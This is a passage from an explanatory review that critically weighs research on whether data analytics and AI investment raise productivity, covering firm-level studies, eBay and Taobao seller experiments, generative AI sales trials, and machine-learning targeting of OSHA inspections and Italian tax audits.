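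Job titles are another weak point, because people write their profiles to get hired. When "data scientist" becomes fashionable, an analyst may adopt the title without doing anything new. This would do little harm to comparisons between firms if it happened at the same rate everywhere, but the estimated gain will be too high if ambitious people both inflate their titles and gather at successful firms. Babina and colleagues read descriptions of large samples of the jobs they had classified as AI and judged the jobs to be highly skilled, but employers and employees had written those descriptions themselves.

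### Hadoop and the local labour market

Hadoop is free software that splits the processing of a very large dataset among many computers. Because firms don't have to buy it, employing staff who know how to run it is one of the few visible signs that a firm has invested in it. Tambe (2014), in *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, used LinkedIn's skills database to measure how many people with such skills firms employed. The skills included Hadoop and two related tools, MapReduce and Apache Pig.

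From 2006 to 2011, investment in Hadoop was associated with 3 percent faster productivity growth. The association held only for firms that already had a lot of data and were in labour markets where other firms were making similar investments.

The abstract doesn't specify how large an investment goes with the 3 percent, or whether the figure is a total or a yearly rate. A total of 3 percent over five years would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, while 3 extra points every year would compound to a lead of about 16 percent over the same period. The larger effect is hard to believe for a tool that few people had mastered.

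Existing data matters because a tool for very large datasets is of little use to a firm without one. The local labour market also matters. When a technology is new, people mostly learn it at work and take the skill to their next employer, so a firm benefits if its neighbours have already trained staff. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is* gives the example of the retailer Sears, which adopted Hadoop early and at first struggled to find people who could use it.

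Firms surrounded by Hadoop users before 2011 may have done well because they were in places like Silicon Valley, which prospered for many other reasons. Tambe's results for older technologies are some evidence against this explanation. The benefit of being near similar employers was smaller for mature data tools, whose users should have gained just as much from a booming region. However, firms that chose Hadoop may also have been younger and more ambitious than firms that relied on older tools, which could explain some of the difference.

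The 3 percent gain therefore applies to firms that had a lot of data and were near other users, at a time when the necessary skills were scarce. Firms that lacked either the data or the location had no measurable gain.

### Data skills in firms that refine their processes

Wu and Hitt, in *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity*, studied firms that had answered a 2008 survey, apparently the one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for their 5 to 6 percent estimate. Hitt worked on both studies. The main difference is that Wu and Hitt measured data use by counting employees with data skills instead of relying on managers' opinions. They identified these employees from more than 6 million résumés, which they collected in 2007 and used to reconstruct each firm's workforce back to 1987.

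With firm fixed effects, data skills had no detectable effect on productivity. So when researchers count skills instead of asking managers how they make decisions, there is no clear evidence of an average gain among the firms behind half of the 7 percent claim. Both results can be right, since a firm may employ analysts and ignore them, or rely on data without employing many specialists. The résumés also end in 2007, before most firms had anything like big data.

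Wu and Hitt then asked whether data skills pay off in particular kinds of firm. From the survey they built a score for process orientation, based on eight questions about matters such as whether the firm tracks performance with well-defined metrics and whether improvement is part of everyone's job. They tested whether process orientation is a complement to data skills in the same way as the factory study tested graduates and IT equipment. With data skills D and process orientation P both in standard deviations from the average, the gain from one standard deviation more data skills is δ + κP, where δ is the gain at an average firm and κ is the complementarity. Wu and Hitt put this gain at 3.34 percent for process-oriented firms. If δ is zero, as their results suggest, the gains at three levels of process orientation are:

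| Process orientation | Gain from more data skills (percent) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 3.3 |
| Average | 0 |
| One standard deviation below average | −3.3 |

The loss in the last row shouldn't be taken literally. The equation fits a straight line, so a gain above the average and no gain at the average imply a loss below it.

The 3.34 percent is weaker evidence than the zero average effect because it comes from a regression without fixed effects. Wu and Hitt left them out because each firm has only one process score, which fixed effects would remove. But a regression with fixed effects could still have estimated κ, because data skills, and therefore the product D × P, change from year to year. The regression also applies a manager's answers from 2008 to the same firm in 1987. Wu and Hitt argue that organisational habits change slowly, which is plausible over five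 years but much less so over twenty.

The instrumental variables are three measures of data skills at the firms from which a company hires, on the assumption that a company can recruit data talent more cheaply when those firms have more of it. With these instruments, the estimate for D × P was 0.045, significant only at the 10 percent level. A different method that also uses past values of the inputs gave 0.076. All three instruments depend on the same hiring links, so a flaw in those links would affect all of them. A company that recruits from sophisticated firms probably gains other know-how from the new staff, which would raise output even if their data skills added nothing.

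A comparison with general IT skills is more convincing. Wu and Hitt repeated the analysis with IT workers in place of data workers and found no extra benefit in process-oriented firms. If these firms were better at using technical staff in general, they should have benefited more from IT workers too.

### New combinations and new inventions

In the same conference paper, data skills seemed not to help firms focused on innovation, and may have harmed them. The estimated interaction between data skills and innovation focus was −0.057, significant only at the 10 percent level. However, the innovation score is a poor measure because it combines how quickly firms launch products with how early they adopt technology, and its alpha is only 0.475, lower than the 0.58 for the data-use score in the 2011 study.

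Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020), in *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, improved on this by adding patent records for more than 2,000 publicly traded firms, which let them separate inventions that combine existing technologies from entirely new ones. Data analytics was more common and more valuable in firms that improved processes or combined diverse existing technologies. It was less valuable in firms that focused on entirely new technologies or combined only a few areas of knowledge.

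The likely reason is that firms can only analyse data they can collect. A race-car team can attach sensors to a chassis, combine the readings with established design knowledge, and discover that an asymmetric chassis works better because the car turns more often in one direction. A company inventing a new kind of product has no sales records or customers for that product to study.

In *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation*, Wu, Lou and Hitt (2019) used shared patents to measure whether inventors at each of 1,864 publicly traded firms worked in many separate groups or a few tightly linked ones between 1988 and 2013. Google had many small, loosely connected groups, while Apple's inventors were concentrated in a few clusters. Separate groups don't easily learn what the others know, but analytics may help them find it.

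The conference version of *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* estimates that firms whose inventors were one standard deviation more dispersed than average gained an extra 2.2 percent from a one standard deviation increase in data skills. The regression includes firm fixed effects, so lasting differences between firms are less likely to bias this estimate than the 3.34 percent estimate for process-oriented firms. The results were similar with instrumental variables based on other firms' skills and on the adoption of large business software systems.

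The gain came mainly from the data skills of employees who were not inventors. Wu and colleagues present analytics as a way to link distant ideas, but there could also be a simpler explanation for this pattern. Marketing and operations staff may use data to run the existing business better, and firms with dispersed inventors may happen to give those staff more freedom. The patent results support the idea-linking explanation, since firms with dispersed inventors and strong data skills also produced more new combinations of existing technologies.

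### Growth without productivity, 2010 to 2018

AI specialists are a narrower group than people with data skills. Babina and colleagues confirmed in the 2024 study that their AI measure does not capture general data skills. Their results hardly changed when they controlled for firms' investment in other data analytics.

They compared changes in each firm's AI share and its results between 2010 and 2018. Comparing changes removes permanent differences between firms, much as fixed effects do. A one-standard-deviation larger rise in the AI share was associated with 19.5 percent more sales, 18.1 percent more employees and a 22.3 percent higher market value.

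Productivity was a different matter. Babina and colleagues found no association between AI investment and either sales per worker or total factor productivity. The growth figures fit this, because sales and staff rose almost in step:

1.195 / 1.181 ≈ 1.012

The firms sold about a fifth more, but they also employed nearly a fifth more people. The furniture maker would show the same pattern if it opened a second workshop for a new line of chairs, hired 50 more people and doubled both its sales and its purchases. It would be bigger, but each worker would produce no more than before.

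New products seem to explain much of the growth. AI-investing firms registered more trademarks and obtained more patents for products, but not more patents for production processes. Wu and colleagues found that data skills helped with process improvement and with combining existing technologies in new ways. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A new product can be a new combination of existing technologies, and it can raise sales without raising output per worker.

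The evidence that AI investment caused the growth is fairly good. Firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and their extra growth appeared after two to three years. Babina and colleagues also used firms' long-standing hiring links to universities strong in AI research as an instrumental variable. Firms with these links could recruit AI graduates more easily once commercial interest took off around 2012. The links did not predict growth before 2010, and neither the universities' general strength in computer science nor their overall rankings explained the results.

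*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out that a firm investing in AI may grow simply by winning customers from its competitors. Babina and colleagues found that industries with more AI investment grew as a whole, but their industry totals included only publicly listed firms and would miss losses at small private rivals.

### Productivity gains from 2018 to 2024

Two years later, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) introduced a new measure of AI-skilled employment that ranges from machine learning to generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). It found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Since the same study finds both results, a change of method since 2024 is unlikely to explain the difference.

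*Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026), a summary for the think tank ITIF, reports that firms whose AI share rose by one standard deviation more had 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Both figures are totals for the six years from 2018 to 2024, or roughly one extra point a year.

It is unusual for total factor productivity to rise more than sales per worker. In a production function with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, the two are related as follows:

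growth in sales per worker = growth in total factor productivity + contribution of capital and materials per worker

The contribution of equipment and purchases per worker must then be 6.2 − 7.5 = −1.3 points. Taken at face value, this figure means that firms that invested more in AI had slower growth in both than other firms, so extra equipment can't explain their lead. But the difference between the two estimates could be noise, or a result of how the researchers calculated total factor productivity.

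Babina and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Earlier trends.** Firms that hired AI staff might already have been improving faster before they did so.
- **Acquisitions.** Buying a successful AI company raises the AI share and sales per worker at the same time.
- **Offshoring.** Moving routine jobs abroad can raise the AI share of the staff who remain.
- **Industry and pandemic shocks.** Online businesses, for example, boomed in 2020 and employ many AI specialists.

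According to Long, none of these explains the results, which also hold with other measures of AI and productivity. But neither the abstract nor Long's summary mentions an instrumental variable like the one based on universities. The checks don't rule out that the results come from other changes made around the same time as the hiring, such as a new chief executive who recruits AI specialists and also closes unprofitable divisions.

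Demand for AI products may also have raised the sales of firms that make them. A chip designer with many AI staff could charge far more in 2024 than in 2018 because its customers were rushing to build data centres. Its productivity, measured by sales, would rise sharply, but not because its staff used AI to work more efficiently. Controlling for industry only partly solves this problem, because the chip designers with the most AI staff probably benefited most from the demand.

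Layoffs could also create a link between a firm's AI share and its sales per worker, even if AI had no effect. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees, 10 of them AI workers, cuts 100 other jobs and keeps its sales steady. Its AI share rises from 1 to 1.11 percent and its sales per worker rise by 11 percent. Layoffs probably explain only a small part of the result, because hiring changes the AI share much more than layoffs do. Between 2010 and 2018, AI jobs as a share of all jobs grew more than sevenfold.

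The size of the gain is a further reason for caution. If a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the AI share meant one extra AI worker for every 200 employees, a 7.5 percent gain would equal the output of 15 average employees (0.075 × 200). One specialist might achieve that by redesigning a system that everyone uses, but the estimate probably also includes the effect of other spending, such as on software, computing power and training.

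### Organisation capital

Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge that a firm builds up through experience and uses to produce more efficiently. For example, an insurer's best claims handlers may know from long practice which claims need a closer check. If an AI team turns their judgement into a system that every office uses, the firm keeps knowledge it would otherwise lose when they retire.

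The researchers used job descriptions to identify jobs that build organisation capital. According to Long, 58 percent of AI jobs do so, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed at around one third. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organisation capital.

This result is useful evidence against the explanation based on booming demand. If firms with many AI workers prospered only because customers wanted AI products, it should matter little whether those workers built lasting systems or did something else. The evidence is not conclusive, because firms that hire people to build lasting systems may also be better managed and plan further ahead.

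In a University of Maryland statement with the same title as the 2026 review, Babina adds that the gains build gradually over several years and are especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. Tambe found, by contrast, that the gains from Hadoop went to firms that already had plenty of data. Both findings can hold if AI needs data to learn from but is most valuable to firms that have turned little of their know-how into systems.

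The time needed to build organisation capital could also explain why earlier AI investment seemed to bring no productivity gain. Measured productivity dips while a firm builds assets that its accounts leave out, and growth measured from that low point can overstate the gain. Suppose a firm's productivity index was 100 before it invested, 97 in 2018 and 104.3 in 2024. Growth from 2018 is 7.5 percent, but the firm is only 4.3 percent more productive than before it invested. The actual dip was probably smaller, because the 2024 study found no fall in productivity among AI-investing firms up to 2018.

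Most of the 2018 to 2024 period also predates the widespread use of generative AI, which began after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The gains therefore more likely reflect years of machine-learning work than chatbots, and they don't measure what newer models can do.

### Why 7.5 does not confirm 7

The new estimate looks like support for the older 7 percent, but the two figures measure different things.

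| | Müller and colleagues | Babina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Up to 7 percent | 7.5 percentage points |
| What it measures | Productivity associated with live systems | Extra productivity growth over six years |
| Basis of comparison | Having a live system | One standard deviation larger rise in the AI share of workers |
| Technology | Big data analytics from one vendor | AI, from machine learning to agentic systems |
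| Period | 2008 to 2014 | 2018 to 2024 |

The figure can change a great deal depending on which firms are compared. If rises in the AI share followed a bell curve, the average firm in the top half would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average firm in the bottom half, and the 7.5-point result would become a gap of about 12 points between heavy and light investors. But a few firms probably hire far more AI specialists than the rest, in which case one standard deviation separates an ordinary firm from an unusually committed one. An ordinary firm that hires its first AI specialist has no reason to expect a 7.5-point gain.

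The 2024 study covers 2010 to 2018, which overlaps with most of the vendor's records, and found no productivity gain from AI in those years. Research on AI specialists therefore doesn't support a 7 percent gain in the period the older figure comes from. It doesn't refute that figure either, because the companies in the vendor's records were mostly running analytics that needed no AI specialists.

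## Experiments with online sellers

All the studies so far compare firms that chose to invest in data with firms that didn't. An online marketplace can avoid this self-selection because it decides who gets a new tool, and it records what every seller sells. In 2016 eBay introduced a data dashboard called Seller Hub in stages. *Helping Small Businesses Become More Data-Driven* (Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2024) uses the staggered start to measure the dashboard's effect on small sellers.

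### How eBay assigned access

Seller Hub shows sellers their sales over time, how many people view their listings, how many views end in a sale, and what buyers say about them. It also replaced the older pages for listing items and handling orders, so access changed the tools sellers used as well as the data they could see.

eBay emailed invitations to sellers in seven waves from May 12 to August 8, 2016. It set the order by converting each user ID into a scrambled number and looking at the last two digits. Sellers with 00 to 02 got the first invitations, those with 03 to 05 got theirs a week later, and so on. The digits have nothing to do with how well someone runs a shop, so the order was effectively random.

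Bar-Gill and colleagues followed 184,222 US sellers from March to early August, ending just before the last wave got access. About 90 percent sold between $10,000 and $120,000 worth of goods a year. In a regression, they compared each seller before and after its invitation, and with sellers not yet invited. Sales in the different waves had moved in parallel before the invitations.

| Outcome | Effect of access (percent) | 95 percent interval |
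|---|---|---|
| Weekly revenue | 3.6 | 2.6 to 4.6 |
| Items sold | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Average price | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| New listings | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 |

These are averages over all invited sellers, including those who ignored the email. The revenue effect grew from about 3 percent in the first three weeks to between 6 and 8 percent from the sixth week on. The experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted, because no group was without access after August 8.

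### More revenue than the extra items explain

If sellers sold 1.3 percent more items at roughly the same prices, their revenue should have risen by about 1.5 percent, not 3.6.

The logarithm probably explains much of the gap. Bar-Gill and colleagues added one dollar to every weekly revenue figure, much as the German start-up study added one euro. About a quarter of the weekly records show no sales. When a seller goes from nothing to a single $50 sale, the logarithm jumps from 0 to 3.93. Suppose access caused this in one week out of 200 and changed nothing else:

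3.93 / 200 ≈ 0.02

The regression estimate would be a 2 percent gain, but the dollar gain would be 25 cents a week per seller, or about 0.05 percent of the roughly $500 that the average small seller took in. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that access raised sales, but the 3.6 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how many dollars it added.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the dashboard. Only a quarter of the sellers switched to it during the study. With the invitation as an instrumental variable, the estimated effect of switching is:

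0.0348 / 0.295 ≈ 0.118, or 12.5 percent

Bar-Gill and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the email may have reminded sellers to use other analytics tools they already had. Their results suggest that something like this happened. Sellers who switched within a week of the invitation gained only 3.7 percent. They make up about a fifth of the data, so the other four fifths must have gained about 3.5 percent, although most of them never switched during the study. Late switchers could explain that gain only if their sales had risen by more than 20 percent. It seems at least as likely that the email made sellers focus on their shops for a few weeks.

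### Sellers who check their reports

Bar-Gill and colleagues also looked at whether sellers gained more if they monitored their performance, a management practice that the factory surveys measured too. Early switchers gained 2.5 percent from access, plus 1.4 percent for each weekly visit to the page with performance reports. The researchers attribute "over a third" of the dashboard's impact to monitoring. That is correct for a seller who visits once a week (1.4 out of 3.9), but the average early switcher made only 0.64 weekly visits, which makes the share about a quarter.

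The lottery determined which sellers had access to the reports, but sellers chose whether to open them. A seller whose old cameras suddenly start selling has a good reason to open the reports, so higher sales may have caused some of the visits.

A survey of 304 sellers has the same weakness. The share who met a strict standard for data-driven decision making rose from 5 to 19 percent among those who had switched and from 3 to 6 percent among those who hadn't. The sellers chose whether to switch, and they described the earlier year from memory.

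### An extra $18 a week

Even an exact estimate of the revenue gain would not measure productivity, because it leaves out the seller's costs and hours worked. For a seller with $500 in weekly sales, a 3.6 percent gain is $18. If 70 percent of that pays for the goods, postage and fees, $5.40 is left. Forty-five minutes of extra work, valued at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, would cancel it out.

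The eBay data don't include working hours or costs, so this calculation can't be done for real sellers. The rise in new listings suggests that the sellers did at least some extra work. Many also sell elsewhere, and a seller who moves stock from another website to eBay will show a gain on eBay without selling more overall.

### Gains taken from rivals

Sellers on a marketplace compete for the same shoppers, and one seller's gain can be another's loss. Economists call this business stealing. Suppose 100 sellers each take in $1,000 a week, half of them get a dashboard, and shoppers spend the same total as before:

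| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sellers with the dashboard | $50,000 | $52,000 | +4 percent |
| 50 sellers without it | $50,000 | $48,000 | −4 percent |
| All sellers | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |

The sellers with the dashboard gained 4 percent, but the market as a whole gained nothing. The experiment would also overstate the sellers' gain. Comparing $52,000 with $48,000 gives a gap of 8.3 percent, because the treatment has harmed the comparison group. If a share s of equally large sellers gets the tool and each gains g at the others' expense, the others each lose g × s / (1 − s). When only 3 percent of sellers have access, that loss is too small to notice, but by late July 2016 about two thirds of eBay's sellers had been invited.

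Randomisation does nothing to prevent this, and Bar-Gill and colleagues did not test whether sellers without access lost sales. One of their results makes it a serious possibility. The gain was about 15 percent in categories where different sellers offer nearly identical goods, such as books and electronics, and only about 1 percent elsewhere. They conclude that the dashboard gives sellers a competitive advantage. A shopper who wants a particular phone can easily switch from one seller to another, so these are also the categories where business stealing is easiest. (The split is less reliable than the main result, because it depends on what each seller sold that week, which access could itself change.)

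Researchers working with Alibaba's Taobao marketplace did look for losses among rivals. *The Role of Digital Platforms in Data Markets* studies what happened after Taobao made its advanced analytics free in May 2021. Sellers who adopted the tools sold 31.8 percent more than the comparison group. Because the tools were available to everyone, access was not randomly assigned, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. When the researchers compared the new adopters with sellers who had already been paying for the tools, the estimate was roughly half as large.

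The online appendix to *The Role of Digital Platforms in Data Markets* tests whether non-adopters sold less when more of their competitors adopted. The coefficient is −0.307, with a standard error of 0.540. Adoption rose by about 25 percentage points during 2021, and the estimate implies that a rise of that size reduces non-adopters' sales by 7 percent, with an interval from a 29 percent loss to a 21 percent gain. The researchers call the coefficient small and take it as reassuring, but it isn't small, and the test could miss a very large amount of business stealing.

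A second, more precise test estimates that non-adopters' sales fell by 4 percent, with an interval from an 11 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. In the same regressions, adopters' sales rose by about 24 percent, and there were 46 adopters for every 100 non-adopters. If the two groups had equal average sales and adopters' whole gain came from non-adopters, non-adopters' sales would have fallen by about 11 percent, which is at the edge of the interval. The data are therefore only weak evidence against the whole gain having come from non-adopters, and they fit well with a partial shift of sales.

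In *Democratizing Data Analytics Products to Drive SME Growth* (2025), Yuan, Wang and colleagues studied what appears to be the same campaign, using data on more than 370,000 sellers. They matched adopters with similar non-adopters and estimated an 18.8 percent gain in revenue. Adopters also spent more on advertising and stocked more products. Both are extra inputs, and advertising can win customers from competitors. The Taobao researchers found no change in advertising spending, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

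Business stealing makes shoppers better off if they move to sellers who answer faster or describe their goods more accurately, even when total spending stays the same. But adding up the sellers' gains would greatly overstate the effect on the whole economy.

### The dashboard or the decisions

In *The Value of Descriptive Analytics*, Berman and Israeli (2022) studied more than 1,500 online retailers that signed up for the same analytics dashboard at different times. The dashboard reports what has happened, such as sales per customer or the cost of winning a new one, and makes no forecasts, so any gain has to come from what people do after reading it. Retailers' average weekly revenue rose by 4 to 10 percent after they adopted the dashboard.

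Retailers chose whether to sign up for the dashboard, so adoption was not random. Berman and Israeli compared each adopter with a mix of retailers that had not yet signed up, weighted so that the mix's earlier revenue followed the same path as the adopter's. This method accounts well for steady growth, but not for other changes that a retailer makes when it signs up.

The estimate has also changed considerably between versions. An early version, *The Added Value of Data Analytics*, put the gain at 8 to 29 percent of monthly revenue. The November 2020 draft by Berman and Israeli put it at 13 to 20 percent of weekly revenue, and the published range is lower. The sample grew and the method changed, which is normal for research, but the shifting estimates show how much such results depend on how researchers build the comparison group.

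In the 2020 draft, Berman and Israeli set out three possible explanations. Retailers might act directly on the numbers, for instance by cutting a price when few visitors buy. They might use the numbers to judge whether other investments are working. Or the dashboard might have no effect, and its adoption might just coincide with other improvements.

Retailers added other marketing software, such as tools that personalise a website for each visitor, but those that did so gained only if they also looked at the dashboard. Acting directly on the dashboard's data seems unlikely to explain the gain, since neither price changes nor better advertising accounted for it. Berman and Israeli conclude that the dashboard is a monitoring device that makes the other tools more valuable. It is therefore a complement in the same sense as graduates or IT equipment in the factory study.

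Berman and Israeli argue that the gains were not a coincidence, because retailers that signed up but never logged in gained nothing. But an owner who pays for a dashboard and never opens it may have lost interest in the business or be dealing with a crisis, and such a shop would probably do worse anyway, which weakens the argument.

The extra software also costs money, which revenue figures don't reflect. The retailers were fairly small. In the 2020 draft, their median sales were about $4,700 a week, and only the smallest gained.

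### Start-ups that run their own experiments

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the one that works better. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) found that relatively few high-technology start-ups use A/B testing software, and that performance improves by 30 percent or more among those that do. This evidence is observational, because the start-ups were not randomly assigned to use the software.

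Reverse causality is a particular worry here because A/B testing needs a lot of visitors. Suppose 2 percent of visitors buy something and a new page would raise that to 2.2 percent. By a common rule of thumb, a company needs about 80,000 visitors for each version to detect the difference reliably. A start-up with 500 visitors a month has no use for the software until its traffic grows substantially, so adoption may follow growth as well as cause it.

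The performance measures also differ greatly from productivity. In their 2019 working paper, Koning and colleagues list page views and new product features, but a start-up can double its page views without selling anything. The researchers also found that younger start-ups that used A/B testing failed faster, while older ones were more likely to grow large. Failing faster may be a benefit if a test shows the founders early that nobody wants their product.

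### Diminishing returns to more data

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari and colleagues (2019) tested whether Amazon's sales forecasts improved in proportion to the amount of data used. Forecasts for a product became more accurate as its sales history grew longer, but each further week helped less. Berman and Israeli also cite this pattern of diminishing returns. Having more products in the same category improved accuracy only a little.

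Simple statistics predict the first result. Suppose weekly sales of a kettle vary around a stable average with a standard deviation of 20. The error in estimating that average from T weeks of sales is:

standard error = 20 / √T

The error falls from 4 kettles after 25 weeks to 2 after 100 weeks and 1 after 400 weeks, so the first 75 extra weeks reduce it by 2 kettles and the next 300 by only 1. The formula also ignores the fact that old records go out of date. Sales data for a hundredth kettle model may add little to what the first model's own sales history already shows.

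Forecast accuracy is a less direct measure of productivity than revenue. A better forecast saves money only if it changes an order. If the kettles come in crates of 50, cutting the forecast error from 2 kettles to 1 will rarely change how many crates the retailer buys.

New kinds of data may be worth more than extra data of the same kind. On Taobao, sellers who used only analytics of their own shop were about 26 percent ahead of the comparison group one month after the policy change, but only 11 percent ahead after seven months. Sellers who also used data on the wider market stayed more than 30 percent ahead. They introduced more new products, perhaps because they could see demand that did not appear in their own records. However, far fewer sellers chose the market data, and those who did may have been more ambitious.

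### Generative AI on a retail platform

The most extensive recent experiments test generative AI instead of dashboards. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024.

A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent. Shoppers in the comparison group had no live help, so the figure measures the value of some help over none and is little evidence of whether AI is better than a human assistant. Better interpretation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by around 2 to 3 percent. AI-written advertising titles and marketing messages had no detectable effect.

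Six of the seven trials randomised shoppers rather than sellers. This largely avoids the problem in the eBay experiment, because giving one shopper a chatbot doesn't take anything from the others. But the platform may still have won the extra sales from other websites. Fang and colleagues say the long-run effect depends partly on whether competition offsets the gains once the whole industry adopts the technology.

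The researchers call the result sales productivity because prices and other inputs stayed the same in both groups. This measure is closer to productivity than the eBay figure, but it doesn't subtract the cost of building and running the AI. Managers also chose the uses they thought most promising, so the average gain from AI across the whole business could be lower. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform and a third worked for it.

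### Why the best experiments are narrow

Random assignment makes these experiments credible but also limits what they cover, because a platform can randomise its own features but not how a large company makes decisions. Each experiment therefore tests a single dashboard or chatbot, and the outcome is sales on that platform, because that is what the platform records. Similarly, a public agency can randomise whom it inspects more easily than how it is run.

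The experiments are short because a platform that believes its tool works has a commercial reason to give it to every seller. eBay made its last group of sellers wait less than three months, whereas most gains take one to three years to arrive, according to the Swedish review.

They also cover mostly small firms, because few large ones depend on a single marketplace. The eBay sample included 1,135 sellers with more than $1 million in annual sales. The estimated effect for these sellers is about 3 percent, with an interval from a 10 percent loss to an 18 percent gain. The companies behind the 7 percent figure are far larger than these sellers, so the best-identified estimates can neither confirm nor refute it.

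## Government inspections, tax audits and policing

eBay has a sales figure for every seller. Most government agencies sell nothing, so anyone who wants to know whether data makes them more productive must first decide what to count. The two studies behind the 7 percent figure avoided this problem because they covered only companies.

### Output without a price

One solution in national accounts is to value a public service at what it costs to provide. Measured productivity can then never rise, because output and inputs are the same number:

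productivity = value of output / cost of inputs = cost / cost = 1

A hypothetical licensing office issues 100,000 permits a year for €10 million. New software lets it issue the same number for €9 million, so it produces about 11 percent more permits per euro. But if its output is valued at cost, that output falls from €10 million to €9 million, and the accounts show no gain in productivity.

*Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article on AI in the public sector, describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gets around this problem. The ONS counts services, such as knee operations, and adjusts the count for quality, such as how well patients recover.

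Some improvements are hard to measure even this way. In 2022 campaigners complained that official UK inflation figures left out the cheapest groceries, and data scientists at the ONS responded by collecting prices from supermarket websites. According to Turrell, who helped lead the work, the lowest prices of some goods had risen by 20 or 50 percent, compared with 6 percent for a typical grocery index. The finding was useful, but nobody paid for it, and it would add almost nothing to a count of published statistics.

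Most researchers measure one result per unit of effort rather than an agency's total output. Examples are injuries prevented per inspection, unpaid tax found per audit and robberies solved by patrols. The percentage gains can be huge, but they apply to one task. If a task makes up 2 percent of an agency's output, doubling its results raises the total by 2 percent.

### Which workplaces to inspect

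The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for safety at about 8 million workplaces. It and its state partners can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Choosing the right ones to visit could therefore matter a great deal.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme for dangerous workplaces that chose some of its inspections at random. This let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA did not inspect. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection (2.4 / 0.09), so the result may not apply to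 an ordinary shop or office.

That part of the study measured real inspections. The researchers then used machine learning to simulate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen different workplaces. They tested two ways of ranking them, which can give different answers, as these made-up figures show:

| | Injuries expected in five years | Share an inspection would prevent | Injuries prevented |
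|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 40 | 5 percent | 2 |
| Warehouse | 25 | 20 percent | 5 |

The most dangerous workplaces are not always the ones where an inspection would help most. In the simulation, ranking workplaces by how much an inspection would help would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices. Ranking them by danger would have prevented nearly as many injuries as that method. It is also more practical for agencies because predicting danger requires only past injury records, while predicting how much an inspection would help is much harder without a history of random inspections.

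OSHA did not use the targeting rules that Johnson and colleagues simulated. If it did, employers might change their behaviour. A company that knows the ranking depends on recorded injuries has a reason to record fewer of them, and one that is sure it will never make the list may take less care over safety. Inspectors might also ignore the ranking when they think they know better, whereas the simulation assumes that they always follow it.

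Even so, the case for trying the method is strong. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, the same researchers urge OSHA to adopt it because the agency's budget is unlikely to grow soon. Even if half of the largest simulated gain disappeared in practice, each inspection would still prevent 50 percent more injuries than before.

### Which tax returns to audit

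Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2024), in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, asked a similar question about Italian tax audits. They used 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors and the results of about 258,000 audits to train a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used facts such as income, turnover, industry and location to estimate how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.

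They then simulated a change to the tax agency's choices in two steps:

1. They removed the 10 percent of audits with the lowest predictions. This reduced the total unpaid tax detected by only 3.1 percent.
2. They replaced those audits with the same number of others.

The first step is reliable because the agency carried out those audits, so the researchers could see how little they had found. The second step is harder because nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would find, and auditors may choose returns for reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a tip-off. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

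Battaglini and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. Italy's tax agency has five years to audit a return, so it later audited some returns that it had skipped at first. In one simulation, the replacements were the later audits with the highest predictions. In the other, they assumed that the replacements would be as good as an average audit.

| Replacement audits | Rise in unpaid tax detected (percent) | Rise in unpaid tax recovered (percent) |
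|---|---|---|
| Later audits with the highest predictions | 39 | 29 |
| Average audits | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The 39 percent is the headline result, but it requires remarkably good replacements. They make up a tenth of all audits and must both replace the lost 3.1 percent and add 39 percent, so each must find about 4.2 times as much as an average audit:

(39 + 3.1) / 10 ≈ 4.2

The later audits did find that much. But auditors had picked those returns too, perhaps because new information had come in. Auditing a return that had an equally high prediction but that no auditor chose might find less. Battaglini and colleagues reply that the agency has no reason to postpone promising audits, since a business may go bankrupt in the meantime, and that late audits found about as much as others. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the late audits with the highest predictions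 could be unusual even if late audits on average are not.

The 39 percent gain may also include money counted twice, because the agency eventually audited these returns. Auditing them earlier would mostly have brought the money in sooner. To collect 39 percent more every year, the agency would have to find equally valuable returns among those it never audits.

The lower estimates are easier to believe. Replacing the worst tenth of audits with average ones adds 10 percent and loses about 3 percent, for a net gain of about 7 percent. Its similarity to the 7 percent figure for companies is a coincidence.

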